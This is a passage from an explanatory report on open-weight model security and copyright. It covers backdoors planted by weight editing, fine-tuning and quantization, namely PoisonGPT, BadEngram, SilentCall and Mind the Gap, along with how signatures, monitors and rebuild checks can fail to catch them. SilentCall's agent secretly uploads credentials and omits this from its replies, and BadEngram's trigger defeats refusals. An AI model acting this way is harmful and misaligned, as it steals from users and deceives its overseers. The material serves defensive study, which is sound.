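PoisonGPT is the best-known early example of tampering with weights. In 2023, the French company Mithril Security took GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, and edited it with a published method for changing single facts. The edited model generated the false claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first person on the Moon but otherwise behaved normally. The company uploaded it under a name that differed from EleutherAI's by one letter, then disclosed what it had done.

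Later work added triggers. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) changed roughly 5,600 of the 2.78 billion weights in Microsoft's Phi-2, about 0.0002%, in 332 seconds. The edited model then produced a chosen word after a trigger. On eight ordinary test prompts, its most likely next token matched the original's at every position. That is a very small test, and a similar edit to the much smaller GPT-2 changed its ordinary behavior considerably. The chosen word was also harmless, so the experiment does not show that such a small edit could plant complicated behavior.

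Anyone who has the original weights can find edits like these by subtracting one set from the other. Without the original, the evidence is much weaker. Tanveer's scanner labelled four of five backdoored models as backdoored. It labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BadEngram*, attacked a component that some new models use to store learned information. The model looks up entries in a large table according to the last few tokens, and a gate determines how strongly they affect the rest of the computation. In DeepSeek's design, called Engram, the main step is:

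v = αWe

Here e is the set of entries from the table, W is a matrix that transforms them, and α is the gate, a number between 0 and 1. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an Alibaba model with a similar memory, the researchers changed only the weights that transform the entries and control the gate, leaving the table and the main network untouched. The changed weights make up 32.8 million of the model's 176 billion, or 0.019%.

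The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests when a meaningless string appeared. The researchers trained a separate version for each of two standard sets of such requests and added wording designed to get around refusals.

| Model and prompt | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original, trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Backdoored, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
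| Backdoored, trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

Fogel and colleagues also studied the mechanism in a small, purpose-built model, where the attack succeeded 96.6% of the time. Closing the gates while the model read the trigger reduced the success rate to 0.32%, which confirms that the behavior came through the memory.

Pillar Security (2026) announced the attack in October as a new supply-chain risk. The danger depends on how developers package the memory. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next stores it in the same files as its other weights, so the edit changes the files' hashes, and a check against the developer's signed list rejected the altered model. Someone who checked only the main network, or only the table, would have missed the edit. If a developer distributes the memory separately, an attacker could replace it without touching the main model. The signed list also doesn't help if the model was malicious before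 the developer signed it.

The harm also depends on what the trigger makes the model do. Someone who wants harmful answers can already download an abliterated model. BadEngram would mainly hurt a company that runs the model as a public service and relies on its refusals, because an attacker who knew the trigger could bypass them.

### A tool call that the agent does not report

The maker of a derivative model can also hide a backdoor in ordinary fine-tuning. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, September 2026) describes an agent that works normally until the date in its instructions reaches 2026. From then on, it makes the tool call the user wanted and adds another that uploads the user's credentials.

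The researchers generated about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant completed programming tasks with shell commands. They made two copies of each, one with the date 2026 and an extra upload command, and the other with an earlier date and no other changes. They then fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on both sets of copies.

The finished agents made the malicious call on at least 99.6% of 1,000 requests with the 2026 date, and on at most 0.6% with earlier dates. In the main test, no reply to the user mentioned the upload, although the researchers had not rewarded the models for secrecy. The models learned to leave it out from training examples whose replies came from the original conversations, which contained no upload. When the researchers showed the unmodified base model the same upload and its result, it mentioned the upload in over 90% of its replies.

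In 161 further training runs, no backdoor worked with fewer than 750 malicious examples, however small the clean dataset was. Most attempts with about 1,000 succeeded. As in Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiments, the number of malicious examples mattered more than their share of the data. The clean examples taught the model to make the call only when the trigger was present. When malicious examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the successful backdoors also made the call without the trigger, which would make them easier to discover.

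Comparing hashes does not help here, because the attacker is the legitimate publisher of the fine-tuned model and the files are exactly what that publisher intended to release. Pallakonda and colleagues tested four other checks:

- A monitor that examined each tool call before it ran caught every malicious call. It also flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls, or about one in 58, and added half a second per call on average.
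- Running the model with very random sampling made it leak the malicious call on 2% to 4% of requests without the trigger. Models trained only on the clean examples never produced it in 12,000 attempts.
- Comparison with a clean model trained by the same recipe showed that the backdoored weights had moved further from the base model. An outsider would need to know that recipe.
- Four standard benchmarks of safety and accuracy failed to separate backdoored models from clean ones.

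The monitor looks like the most practical choice, since anyone who runs an agent can use one without access to the weights. However, its perfect score may overstate how well it would detect real attacks, because every malicious call in the test was the same upload command, and an attacker could choose one that looked more like the user's normal work. The sampling test also had an advantage, because the researchers knew which command to look for.

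### Weights that misbehave after quantization

An attacker can publish a full-precision model that behaves well but turns malicious when someone else compresses it through quantization. In 2025, *Mind the Gap* demonstrated this attack on GGUF, whose quantization methods are the most widely used of their kind.

The attack exploits rounding. Suppose quantization rounds every weight to the nearest tenth. Weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3, so someone can move a weight anywhere between them without affecting the quantized model. Real methods are more complicated, but they also allow small changes to the weights that leave the quantized model the same. An attacker can train a malicious model and then adjust its full-precision weights until the full-precision model behaves well, while keeping each weight within the range that rounds to the same value as before.

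The researchers tested three models with nine types of GGUF quantization. The rates of bad behavior differed between the full-precision and quantized versions by 88.7 percentage points for writing insecure code, 85.0 for inserting content the attacker chose and 30.1 for refusing harmless requests.

A volunteer could unknowingly activate this attack by quantizing the model and publishing the result. The volunteer's files would be accurate conversions of the developer's, and tests of the original would have found nothing. Users therefore have to test the quantized version, although they could still miss a backdoor that also required a trigger.

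Identical model files can behave differently on different hardware. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) describes weights that stayed harmless on an NVIDIA A100 processor but made the model run a shell command on a Mac. The two machines round some calculations slightly differently, and CertiK had trained the model to act on that difference. Comparing files could not reveal which machine would trigger the command, so CertiK advises auditing a model on the hardware where it will run.

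## What signatures, provenance records and rebuilding can verify

Someone who downloads a model may want to know four different things about it:

- **Identity:** who published the file?
- **Integrity:** has anyone changed it since?
- **Origin:** did the publisher make it from the stated source, such as a certain dataset or a full-precision model?
- **Safety:** is it harmless?

Hashes and signatures can verify a model's identity and integrity about as well as a software library's. A model's origin is much harder to check than a library's. No signature or rebuild can show that a model is safe, although a valid signature may make users feel safe.

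### Hashes, signatures and public logs

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a digest. Changing one bit of the file changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same digest. A user who has the correct digest can therefore check a 40-gigabyte download by computing its digest and comparing the two 64-character strings.

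The user first has to get the correct digest, and an attacker who controls a download page can replace both the file and its digest. Recording the digest at the first download, known as pinning, only catches later changes. *Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) points out that a pinned hash doesn't show whether the bytes were ever the right ones.

A digital signature ties the digest to a publisher. The publisher computes the signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. An attacker without the private key can't make a valid signature for an altered file. The publisher has to protect the private key for years, and users have to find out which public key is genuine.

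Few publishers sign their uploads voluntarily. Hugging Face has long supported signing with GPG, an older system, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies in which fewer than 2% of models used it. Few publishers used a similar system on the Python registry PyPI, and users could not verify many of the signatures that did exist. PyPI stopped accepting these signatures in 2023. The Java registry Maven Central, by contrast, requires a signature for every package.

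Even a careful publisher can lose control of its signing key, so some systems add a transparency log, a public list that nobody can edit without being detected. Browser makers and others adopted such logs after a 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, a company that issued security certificates for websites. Website owners can now search the logs for certificates they never requested. This makes fraudulent certificates much easier to discover, although it doesn't prevent them from being issued.

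These logs usually store their entries in a Merkle tree. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the digests together in pairs, and repeats this until a single digest, the root, covers the whole list. To prove that an entry is in the list, the operator supplies only the digests needed to recompute the root from that entry, which is about 20 for a list of a million entries.

### How Sigstore signs a model

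Sigstore, a project that began after the SolarWinds attack, combines signatures with a transparency log and removes the need to keep a long-term key. Meiklejohn and colleagues adapted it for models. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes the list of files that the tool prepares in the first step:

1. The tool hashes every file in the release and writes the file paths and digests into a list called a manifest.
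2. The publisher logs in through an identity provider, such as Google or Microsoft, and receives an identity token.
3. The tool creates a new pair of keys for this one signature.
4. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate that links the public key to the publisher's identity. The certificate typically expires after about ten minutes.
5. The tool signs the manifest with the private key, which nobody needs again.
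6. Sigstore's log, Rekor, records the signature and certificate and returns a proof that it has done so.
7. The publisher uploads the signature, certificate and proof alongside the model.

The user's copy of the tool hashes the downloaded files, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature, the certificate and the proof from the log. The user must also specify whose signature to expect. The command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* takes both the publisher's identity and the identity provider. Without this step, an impostor could pass the check by signing under their own name. For example, the people behind the fake OpenAI repository that HiddenLayer found could have obtained a valid signature for "Open-OSS".

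Publishers also have to watch the log for signatures they didn't make, or have someone else do it. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw in the service itself that turned a single stolen login token into permanent permission to sign, which defeated the purpose of short-lived certificates.

Signing takes little time for most models. On a server with 128 virtual processors, Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed and signed the 30 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 8B in 1.5 seconds. The largest Llama 3.1 model, at 2.3 terabytes, took 32 minutes, nearly all of it spent on hashing. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) found that hashing a model while it downloads adds less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while hashing it afterwards adds up to 53%.

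A file can also change after it is checked but before it is used, for example if an attacker has access to the server's disk. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reduces this risk by hashing the weights on the graphics processor as they load, up to 269 times faster than its conventional baseline. At that speed, a company could repeat the check every time it starts the model.

### An honest signature on poisoned weights

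Suppose a company trains a model on web text that contains 250 poisoned documents, as in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, and nobody at the company notices. The company signs and uploads the complete release. A user then downloads the files and verifies them against the company's identity.

The check correctly succeeds because the company published these files and nobody has altered them since. The backdoor still works because it was already in the weights when the tool computed the first hash. A truthful record of the training data would not help either, since the poisoned documents were part of that data. The model would pass checks of identity, integrity and origin while still being unsafe.

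Red Hat lists protection against "model or dataset poisoning" among the benefits of signing. Signing protects users if someone replaces a signed model or dataset with a poisoned one, but not if the publisher unknowingly signs one that is already poisoned. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge that a signature alone gives the user no information about what a model does or how the publisher produced it.

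Signed software can also be malicious. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) discusses the December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a Python library for image recognition. Its releases carried provenance attestations, which are signed statements about where a package came from. The attackers first compromised the project's own release process, so their malicious packages carried valid attestations. They later used a stolen access token to upload more packages without attestations.

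The attestations did not protect anyone who installed the first packages, but they let investigators distinguish the two routes of attack. Signed models would help in a similar way. Once someone discovered the backdoor in the example, the signature would show that the company's own release contained it, so investigators could focus on the training process instead of searching for a tampered copy.

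### Who signs and who checks

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, introduced a common format for model signatures in 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) present it in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* on behalf of a group that included Google, HiddenLayer and NVIDIA. Publishers can sign models in this format with Sigstore or with keys they manage themselves.

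NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025, according to the company's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF describes a prototype that automatically signs models when users upload them to Kaggle, Google's model hub. These examples show that large hubs can adopt signing, but they don't show what share of all models is signed.

Automatic signing removes the extra work that probably kept publishers from using Hugging Face's older system. But if the hub signs for anyone who can log in, the signature is weaker evidence that a model is genuine. Nesbitt makes this point about package registries, where a release uploaded with a stolen token gets the same signature as a genuine one.

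Signature checking has lagged behind signing. Kliukovkin found in July 2026 that publishers had begun to sign models, but that signatures still had to be checked manually when a server downloaded a model. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the company's NIM software, which runs models, compares checksums automatically, but users have to follow separate instructions to verify the signature.

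Kliukovkin proposed automatic signature verification for KServe, a widely used system for running models on servers, but KServe's developers were still reviewing the design. Until such checks become mandatory, an attacker can avoid them by deleting the signature, because most software loads unsigned models without a warning.

### What partial signing leaves uncovered

A signature protects only the files in its manifest. Arif and colleagues warn that checks on the weights alone miss changes to templates and configuration files, which also affect what users see. The OpenSSF format lists weights, configuration, tokenizer and related files in one manifest. If the manifest includes the chat template, a user who verifies the signature would find that the template had changed if someone added a hidden instruction after signing.

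Even a complete manifest leaves out the library that loads the model and any instructions a company adds when running it. The manifest also stops applying once someone modifies the model. Spoczynski and Melara (2025) note in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* that every round of fine-tuning or quantization requires new hashes and signatures, often from a different organization.

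The limits of signatures matter most for volunteers' quantized copies. Alibaba's signature on a Qwen model can't verify a volunteer's GGUF file, which contains different bytes. The volunteer can sign that file to show who made it, but the user still has to take the volunteer's word that it came from Alibaba's weights, because a dishonest volunteer could also sign a backdoored file.

### Proving that an item was in a dataset

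An outsider would need to trace a model's weights back to the training data to check its origin completely, but most developers keep that data private. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose a way for a developer to answer questions about single items in the data without revealing the rest.

The developer first publishes a commitment, a short digest that fixes the contents of the dataset. In a basic version, this is the root of a Merkle tree whose entries are sorted. To prove that a document was in the dataset, the developer supplies the digests on the path from that document to the root. To prove that it was absent, the developer shows that no entry exists where it would belong, for example by revealing the two entries on either side and proving that they are adjacent.

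A proof of absence would then disclose two unrelated documents. Meiklejohn and colleagues prevent this with two changes. The developer computes each document's position with a secret key, using a function whose results others can check without knowing the key. The tree also stores

h = H(D, r)

in place of the document, where D is the document, r is a random number and H is the hash function. An outsider who sees h can't work out D, even by guessing likely documents.

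In their tests, committing to 100 million items took 96 seconds, and creating or checking a proof took tens of microseconds. If someone discovered a poisoned web page, an investigator could use the method to ask each developer whether that page was in their data. It could also help in copyright disputes.

The proofs cover only exact items. A copy of the poisoned page with one extra space would have a different hash, so a proof that the original was absent would not rule out the copy.

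A dishonest developer could also commit to a clean dataset and train on another. The proofs would all be valid, but they would describe data the model was not trained on. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge that the commitment is meaningful only if something else establishes that it matches the data used in training.

### Why proofs of training do not yet scale

A proof of training is supposed to provide that link by showing that a stated training program, run on the committed data, produced the published weights. In a method from 2023, the developer gives a verifier a record of the training run and the entire dataset. This could work with a regulator whom the developer trusts to keep the data secret, but not with the public.

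A zero-knowledge proof would let anyone verify how a model was trained without seeing the training data. Researchers have built such proofs for logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and for some neural networks. But a proof has to cover every calculation in the training run, and proving a calculation takes far more computation than performing it. According to Meiklejohn and colleagues, existing systems either produce very large proofs or take a very long time to produce them, and none had been shown to work for large models by 2025.

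A developer can also train the model inside a trusted execution environment, hardware that isolates a program and signs a statement about what it ran. This avoids most of the computation that a mathematical proof requires, but outsiders must trust the hardware and its manufacturer.

### Rebuilding quantized files

Quantization is much easier to repeat than training. It runs on an ordinary processor, so an outsider could quantize the original weights again and compare the result with the published file. Linux developers already check software by rebuilding it. In continuous tests of a recent version of Debian, a Linux distribution, over 96% of packages come out identical when testers build them twice under deliberately varied conditions.

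Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined whether outsiders could do the same with GGUF files. They describe quantization as

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

Here Q is the quantized file and T is the quantization process. The other symbols stand for everything that can affect the result:

- W is the set of full-precision weights.
- θ is the recipe, which sets the precision of each tensor (a block of numbers in the weight file).
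- C is the calibration file, which records how much each weight matters on a sample of text.
- M is the tokenizer, chat template and other descriptive data.
- E is the environment, meaning the version of the quantization program, the compiler that built it, the type of processor and the arithmetic settings.

In August 2026 Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, 198 of which contained weight files. They chose one typical file from each of those 198 and found that no publisher had disclosed enough for an exact rebuild. For 148 files, only the build environment was missing. The other 50 also lacked the original weights, the calibration file or both.

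The GGUF format has no metadata field for the environment in which a file was quantized, so Liu and Tsai also searched the model cards. Nineteen cards listed the version of llama.cpp, the program used for quantization, but none listed the compiler, processor type or relevant arithmetic setting.

Debian's 96% is the share of packages that testers rebuilt successfully, whereas the GGUF figure of zero counts publishers who recorded every input, so the zero is less damning than the comparison suggests. Someone may still be able to rebuild a file with an incomplete record by trying likely settings until the files match. Liu and Tsai did this for eight files from four Qwen repositories, whose publisher discloses more than most.

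| What the researchers used | Files rebuilt exactly, of 8 |
|---|---|
| Information on the model card, with the standard recipe | 1 |
| The same, plus the actual recipe and the right arithmetic setting, on an x86 processor | 7 |
| The same additions on an Arm processor | 5 |

The model cards named a standard recipe, but the publisher had kept some tensors at higher precision than that recipe prescribes. The header of each GGUF file records the actual choices, so a rebuilder can copy them. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild all 23 of the publisher's quantized versions of the smallest model. They reproduced none of them when they followed only the named recipe, and all 23 when they used the choices in the headers.

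The one file they could not rebuild came from an older version of llama.cpp, whose output also depends on the processor's instruction set. They tried six configurations and none produced a match. The two further failures on Arm were almost trivial, since the files differed only in one tensor each, where all-zero blocks were stored with different codes for the same numbers.

Publishers also need to share the calibration file itself. When Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text, none of its 186 entries matched exactly. The typical difference was about 0.005%, but that was enough to change 141 of the model's 335 tensors.

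### Why rounding changes the stored bytes

A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so it has to round most results. To calculate a × b + c, it can round after the multiplication and again after the addition, or it can combine the two operations and round once. The results sometimes differ. With three significant digits:

Separate steps: 1.23 × 1.23 = 1.5129 ≈ 1.51, then 1.51 + 0.003 = 1.513 ≈ 1.51

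Combined step: 1.23 × 1.23 + 0.003 = 1.5159 ≈ 1.52

Both methods are legitimate. The choice depends on the compiler and the processor, and most programmers never notice it.

Quantization can make this small difference larger. Many GGUF types divide the weights into blocks and store a small whole-number code for each weight, together with a scale for the block. Leaving aside an offset that some types add, each weight is roughly

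weight ≈ scale × code

The program searches for the scale that gives the smallest error. When two scales are almost equally good, a rounding difference can change which one the program stores, and some of the codes in that block may change too.

Liu and Tsai quantized the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on an Apple computer and a Linux machine. With default settings, three of the four quantization types they tested produced different files on the two machines, although each machine produced the same file in all ten repeats. When they told the compiler not to combine multiplication and addition, all four types matched. The model's perplexity rose from 10.744 to 10.750, which is within the measurement error. A developer proposed this setting for llama.cpp in July 2026, but it was still not part of the program in September.

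Software builds also vary, but often for superficial reasons, such as a date or folder name that the build tool writes into the package. Debian's developers can remove or standardize such details. In a quantized model, the differences are in the weights, so publishers have to make the arithmetic repeatable or record the environment precisely.

### What a tolerance for differences could hide

A verifier who can't reproduce the exact environment might accept a file that is close to the rebuilt one. Liu and Tsai measured how much tampering this would allow. In one comparison, rounding changed 0.22% of the weights, typically by 0.014 standard deviations. Moving a stored code by one step changed a weight by about 0.27 standard deviations, roughly twenty times as much.

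This suggests testing for tampering by counting the weights that differ by more than 0.1 standard deviations. But even without any tampering, up to 0.19% of the weights exceeded that limit in some pairs of environments. A verifier who doesn't know the publisher's environment has to allow for that many, so an attacker could make about two million random one-step edits to the 1.5-billion-parameter model without failing the test.

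An attacker can choose which numbers to edit, though random edits would probably achieve little. Liu and Tsai changed only the numbers that represent a single word, keeping every edit below the limit. The altered model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" and passed all three of their statistical tests. The method worked on two of three prompts. Producing one wrong word is far less than a useful backdoor, but the result shows that a deliberately altered file can pass such tests.

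Rebuilding a random sample of the file doesn't solve the problem either. If an attacker has altered m of the file's N blocks and the verifier rebuilds k of them, the chance of finding at least one altered block is approximately

P ≈ 1 − e^(−km/N)

A model with 7 billion parameters has about 27 million blocks. If an attacker alters 100 of them, the verifier has to rebuild about 810,000 blocks for a 95% chance of finding at least one altered block. The verifier has to rebuild more blocks if the attacker alters fewer.

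If a model file can be rebuilt exactly, even a single edit to it will make its hash differ from the rebuild's. Liu and Tsai therefore recommend that llama.cpp use consistent rounding by default and that whoever quantizes a model sign a list of all the inputs. Independent rebuilders could then publish their results in a transparency log. Ordinary users would only have to look up the result, and one honest rebuilder would be enough to expose a tampered file.

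A matching rebuild shows only that the person who quantized the model did not tamper with it during that step. If the full-precision weights were already malicious, as in *Mind the Gap*, every correct rebuild would still match.

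## Copyrighted material and licenses

A model can pass every check of its identity and origin even if its developer had no right to use the training data. A software library can also contain code copied without permission, but an investigator can compare it with the original. When Oracle sued Google over Android, for example, a jury could identify nine copied lines in the rangeCheck function. Tools such as FOSSology and Black Duck also scan the licenses of a program's dependencies and flag conflicts between them.

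Different people may hold rights in a model's training data, weights and outputs. For example, a novelist may own some of the training text, the developer sets terms for the weights, and a user may get the model to reproduce a page of the novel. The model's license can't grant rights that belong to the novelist. Lawyers also disagree about whether copyright covers weights at all, since an algorithm sets them. If it doesn't, a model license may bind people only as a contract.

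### How researchers measure memorization

A model has memorized a text if its weights encode that text in some form. Researchers usually show this by extraction, which means getting the model to output the text. The matching passage has to be long, because any good model sometimes writes a common phrase that also appears in a book.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers have used for training. The researchers picked half of the books at random. The other half included popular titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

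For each passage, they gave the model 50 tokens from the book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token, given all the text before it. Long exact matches are unlikely because even if every token has a probability of 90%, p is only about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, or about one success in 1,000 attempts. They moved through each book ten characters at a time and measured coverage, the share of the book that fell within at least one extracted passage.

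Two controls tested whether chance could produce such results. One used Phi 4, a Microsoft model not trained on whole copyrighted books. The other used books published in 2025, after Meta had trained the Llama models in the study. In both cases, only copyright notices and widely quoted passages reached the threshold.

The method requires the model's probabilities, which anyone can compute from downloaded weights. A publisher who suspects an open-weight model has memorized a particular book can therefore test it without the developer's help, as can a company that plans to use the model.

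### How much of a book comes out

Coverage depended heavily on both the model and the book. The table compares the first Harry Potter novel with *Sandman Slim*, by one of the authors who sued Meta. Each column gives the share of the book that falls in passages the model would reproduce with at least the stated probability.

| Model | Book | 1% or more | 10% or more | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
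| Llama 3.1 70B | Harry Potter | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | Harry Potter | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | Harry Potter | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

All three models' training data included Books3, so a model does not necessarily memorize a book it was trained on. Coverage of *The Alchemist* also varied among similar-sized models from different companies: 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model.

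An average memorization rate can hide large differences between books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of random passages from Books3 but effectively all of *1984*. A copyright claim concerns a specific work, although defendants often cite low averages to argue that memorization is a rare fault.

These figures come from short extracts, and supplying half of a novel as prompts is not a practical way to copy it. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried to recover a whole book from Llama 3.1 70B. They started with "Mr. and Mrs. D", the first few letters of the Harry Potter novel, and had the model continue from its own output. Their only other help was to insert chapter headings where the output would otherwise have ended. The result was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They describe this as an extreme case.

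A low score does not prove that a book is absent from the weights. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to almost 80% with 800-token prompts. The study's models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages don't describe current releases. Closed models have the same problem, since *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering long parts of books from four commercial systems.

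Fine-tuning might bring out text that a released model does not readily produce. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 study, fine-tuned three models, including the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1, and reported recovering up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that this figure is invalid. The study counted matches as short as five words, whereas the field's usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. It pooled 100 outputs for every excerpt, and its prompts were detailed plot summaries that could give away the wording. It had no controls for chance matches.

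Cooper accepts that the study's longest matches, which run to hundreds of consecutive words, are genuine. Cooper also finds it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal much more memorization than researchers have found so far. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, so a test that finds no memorized text in the released version may not rule out that fine-tuned versions will reproduce some.

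### Whether weights contain a copy

If a model's weights can reproduce a novel, a court may have to decide whether the weights file is itself a copy of the novel. Courts in London and Munich ruled on this question a week apart in November 2025 and reached opposite conclusions.

The English case concerned Stable Diffusion, an image model from Stability AI that anyone can download. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty Images withdrew its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. The remaining copyright claim was that Stability AI had imported and distributed an "infringing copy". According to Chambers' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, this term covers an article that would have infringed copyright if someone had made it in the UK.

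In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court judge Smith (2025) accepted that an article could be intangible, like a file of weights. But an infringing copy must have contained a copy at some point, and Smith found that Stable Diffusion's weights never had. They were the product of patterns learned from the images. The copies Stability AI made during training did not make the finished model an infringing copy.

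In Munich, the music rights organization GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. The court held that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics because users could extract them. According to IRIS Merlin, a European database of media law, the evidence included simple prompts such as a request for the chorus of "Atemlos". Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm that translated the reasoning, reports that the court did not need to know how the memorization worked.

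The same court ruled against the music generator Suno in July 2026. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to a JPEG image or an MP3 recording, which also store works imperfectly. It found that both memorizing the six sample compositions and offering the model to the public infringed copyright. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno has to pay damages.

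The Freelance describes the Munich and London rulings as directly contradictory, but the evidence in the two cases also differed. Getty acknowledged that the weights did not store its images, whereas GEMA showed that OpenAI's models could reproduce its lyrics. A judge who followed Smith's reasoning might still find a copy of Harry Potter in Llama 3.1 70B. Cooper and colleagues' results suggest that courts should decide separately for each model and work whether the model contains a copy. This would make class actions difficult, because a model may have memorized one author's book and almost nothing of another's.

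Higher courts may change both rulings. OpenAI appealed in December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026), and the case could reach the EU's highest court. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the English Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's appeal in November 2026. Getty argues that an article can be an infringing copy even if it never contained a copy of the work. When the High Court granted permission to appeal, it noted that the question could affect software as well as AI models. A broad ruling for Getty could cover a software library whose author made unlawful copies while writing it, even if none of them remained in the code.

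### Liability for training, distribution and use

The developer is the one who copies works to train a model. In the United States, this may be lawful as fair use, a doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying and is applied by courts case by case. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the authors lost largely because they did not prove harm to the market for their books. Taylor Wessing notes that the court did not consider whether the weights were copies. Ross Intelligence lost its case after training a legal research service on material from Westlaw, a competing service owned by Thomson Reuters. *US appeals court rejects 'fair use' defense over AI training* (Music Business Worldwide, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld that result in September 2026. Ross had closed long before then because of the cost of the lawsuit.

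*Bartz v. Anthropic* led to a much larger payment, mainly because of how the company had acquired its books. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the court considered training on the books fair use, but not acquiring and keeping pirated copies. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, which the court approved in July 2026. A developer who had bought the same books and trained the same model might have owed nothing, so the case doesn't establish that the weights infringed copyright. Other developers who used pirated collections face similar claims.

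German law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. According to Meese (2025) in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, the court applied this exception to preparing training data but not to the training itself, which had left the lyrics in the model.

Distributing weights creates a risk that a hosted service can avoid. According to Smith, if the ruling on infringing copies were wrong, every download from Hugging Face to a computer in the UK would count as importing an infringing copy, and Stability AI would be responsible for distributing it. People who used the same model through the company's website would import nothing, because the model stayed on servers abroad.

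Cooper and colleagues describe a similar legal risk in the United States. If Llama 3.1 70B is a copy of Harry Potter and fair use does not protect it, a million downloads could be a million infringing distributions. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each infringed work, and a court could order the destruction of the model. They see no good policy reason to treat open models more harshly than closed ones, but they would not protect every open model, for example one whose developer made memorization more likely by repeating certain books in the training data.

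Someone who downloads a model and uses it in a product is in the least certain position. The Munich court held OpenAI responsible for its chatbot's outputs and rejected the company's argument that users alone were to blame. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* explains that OpenAI chose the training data, trained the model and ran it. With an open-weight model, one company chooses the data and trains the model, and another runs it, so the ruling doesn't show how a court would divide responsibility between them. An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable for infringing answers from Gemini, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*, but Google also developed the model it runs.

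Cooper and colleagues consider the case against a developer stronger when a simple prompt produces a protected work. A user who runs thousands of prompts to get one infringing page seems more responsible. In the UK, a company could also face a claim for possessing infringing copies in the course of business if it knew or had reason to believe that they infringed. Smith's ruling currently prevents such a claim for models like Stable Diffusion.

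### Terms that disappear along the chain

Even when a rights holder grants permission, the people who use the model often don't receive the terms. Jewitt, Li and colleagues traced 232,270 chains, each leading from a dataset on Hugging Face through a model to an application on the code-sharing site GitHub. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared license. Without a declared license, copyright law reserves all rights to the owner by default, even if a later label appears to give permission.

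The text-matching model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 carries the permissive Apache 2.0 license, and 1,656 of the applications in the study use it. Its page lists 21 training datasets. Nine have no declared license, and three have "share-alike" terms, which require adaptations to carry the same license.

Jewitt and colleagues then examined the 87,639 chains in which all three items had a license. Permissive terms survived from dataset to application 95.1% of the time, but share-alike terms survived only 4.7% of the time. Only 0.9% of copyleft licenses, which require people who distribute a modified work to share its source on the same terms, survived from dataset to model. Licenses written for AI models survived that step more often, but only 4.2% survived from model to application. StarCoder, a model for writing code, has a license that forbids certain uses. Of the 321 applications that used StarCoder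 and declared a license, 314 dropped its terms.

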